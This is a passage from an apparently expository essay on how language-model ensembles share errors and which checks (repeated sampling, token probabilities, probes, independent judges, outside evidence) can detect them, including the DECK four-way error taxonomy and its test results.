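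Other evidence on training is indirect. Kim and colleagues found more matching errors between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between related and unrelated models. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity among models trained to follow instructions. None of these studies changed one cause while holding the others fixed.

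Efforts to remove errors may also make the remaining ones more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging in N-version programming makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If developers all train and test their models on similar problems, they may correct the errors that differ from model to model and leave the ones those problems don't expose.

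### Can consistency reveal the truth?

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Tiejin Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uncertainty scores for language models can't detect whether an answer is true. Semantic entropy, for example, only compares a model's answers with one another, so a false answer that the model gives consistently gets the same score as a true one given just as consistently.

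They also point out that different scores identify different questions as uncertain. For one model, they compared the 10% of questions rated most uncertain by semantic entropy with the 10% rated most uncertain when the model judged its own answers. Of the questions on at least one list, only 8% were on both, barely above the 5% expected from two random lists. This makes it hard to see both scores as measures of the same quantity, but two imperfect scores could also disagree because they detect different errors.

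The argument is correct about unanimous answers, but it goes too far if it implies that consistency and correctness are unrelated. Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, which would be very unlikely if they were. The connection is only a tendency, so researchers have to measure it for each model and kind of question.

Tiejin Chen and colleagues exempt three kinds of method from their criticism. The simplest uses the entropy or perplexity of the model's token probabilities, but they note that it works poorly on free-form answers. Another is an ensemble of separately trained models, which they consider too expensive for most users to train and run. An operator can avoid the training cost by querying existing models from several companies, and in the tests comparing different models, this exposed some errors that one model repeats. However, the models will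 still agree on a falsehood that all of them have learned.

Probes and similar methods trained on graded answers can help even when a model's samples all match, because a probe can learn that certain internal activity tends to accompany mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes detected many self-consistent errors. However, someone has to grade the training answers, and what the probe learns may not carry over to other questions.

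### Sorting errors by which checks can catch them

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts a language model's errors into four types by whether the model repeats them and how much probability it gives their tokens. The table shows which checks should be able to detect each type.

| | Answer varies between samples | Same answer in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: repeated sampling or a judge | Entrenched: a judge with independent training |
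| Low token probability | Confabulation: repeated sampling, token probability or a judge | Knotted: token probability or a judge |

If a model has firmly learned a wrong answer, neither sampling it again nor checking its token probabilities can expose the error. A judge model from another company might catch it if that model has learned the right answer, but will miss it too if it has learned the same falsehood.

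Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 500 questions from each of four sources. On questions about little-known people and things, confabulation was the most common type for all three models, at 38% to 50%. This fits the idea that a model's answers vary when it hasn't learned the fact. However, entrenched errors were also common for GPT-4o and Gemini, at about 30%.

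A judge was most useful when it was stronger than the model it checked. GPT-4o detected Llama's errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.84. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 0.65 for GPT-4o's errors and 0.63 for Gemini's, about the same as the best scores based on repeated sampling.

All three kinds of check did badly on questions that have no known answer. The models should have declined to answer these, but they confidently made up answers 88% to 93% of the time. The best AUROC for any check was 0.59 for Llama and 0.53 for the other two models. Asking GPT-4o whether its own answer was true had an AUROC of 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

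Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot and classifies most of the responses as entrenched. The evidence for that classification is weak for GPT-4o and Gemini because their consistency score counted exact matches in wording. The score was zero for every question, so it couldn't distinguish invented answers that repeated from those that varied. The poor AUROC is better evidence that the checks failed, although the small number of correct refusals makes that estimate imprecise.

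Chauhan trained probes on Llama's answers to TriviaQA and applied them to the unanswerable questions. A probe on the last layer also failed, scoring 0.43, but one on an early layer scored 0.63. That is still too weak to rely on, and Chauhan recommends identifying unanswerable questions before scoring the answers, then either declining to answer them or searching for information.

### Checking answers that raise no flag

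Catching an error that every member makes requires a check that doesn't depend on what the members have learned. A program can run code against tests, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. For factual questions, the system can search for a reliable source, though the source may contain the same mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues list outside evidence, verifiers trained on labelled answers, and models with different training data or objectives as possible ways to deal with shared errors. Each adds information that more votes from similar models would not.

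Knight and Leveson suggest borrowing a method from hardware engineers, who look for causes that could disable every copy of a component and then change the design. For language models, an operator could write test questions about common misconceptions, missing information and easily forgotten special cases, then replace a member if the whole ensemble tends to fail on them.

To estimate how many shared errors get through, the operator needs to check a random sample of the unanimous answers against outside evidence, as well as checking the flagged answers. In the example with five models, 40 of the 700 unanimous answers are wrong, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 11 errors.
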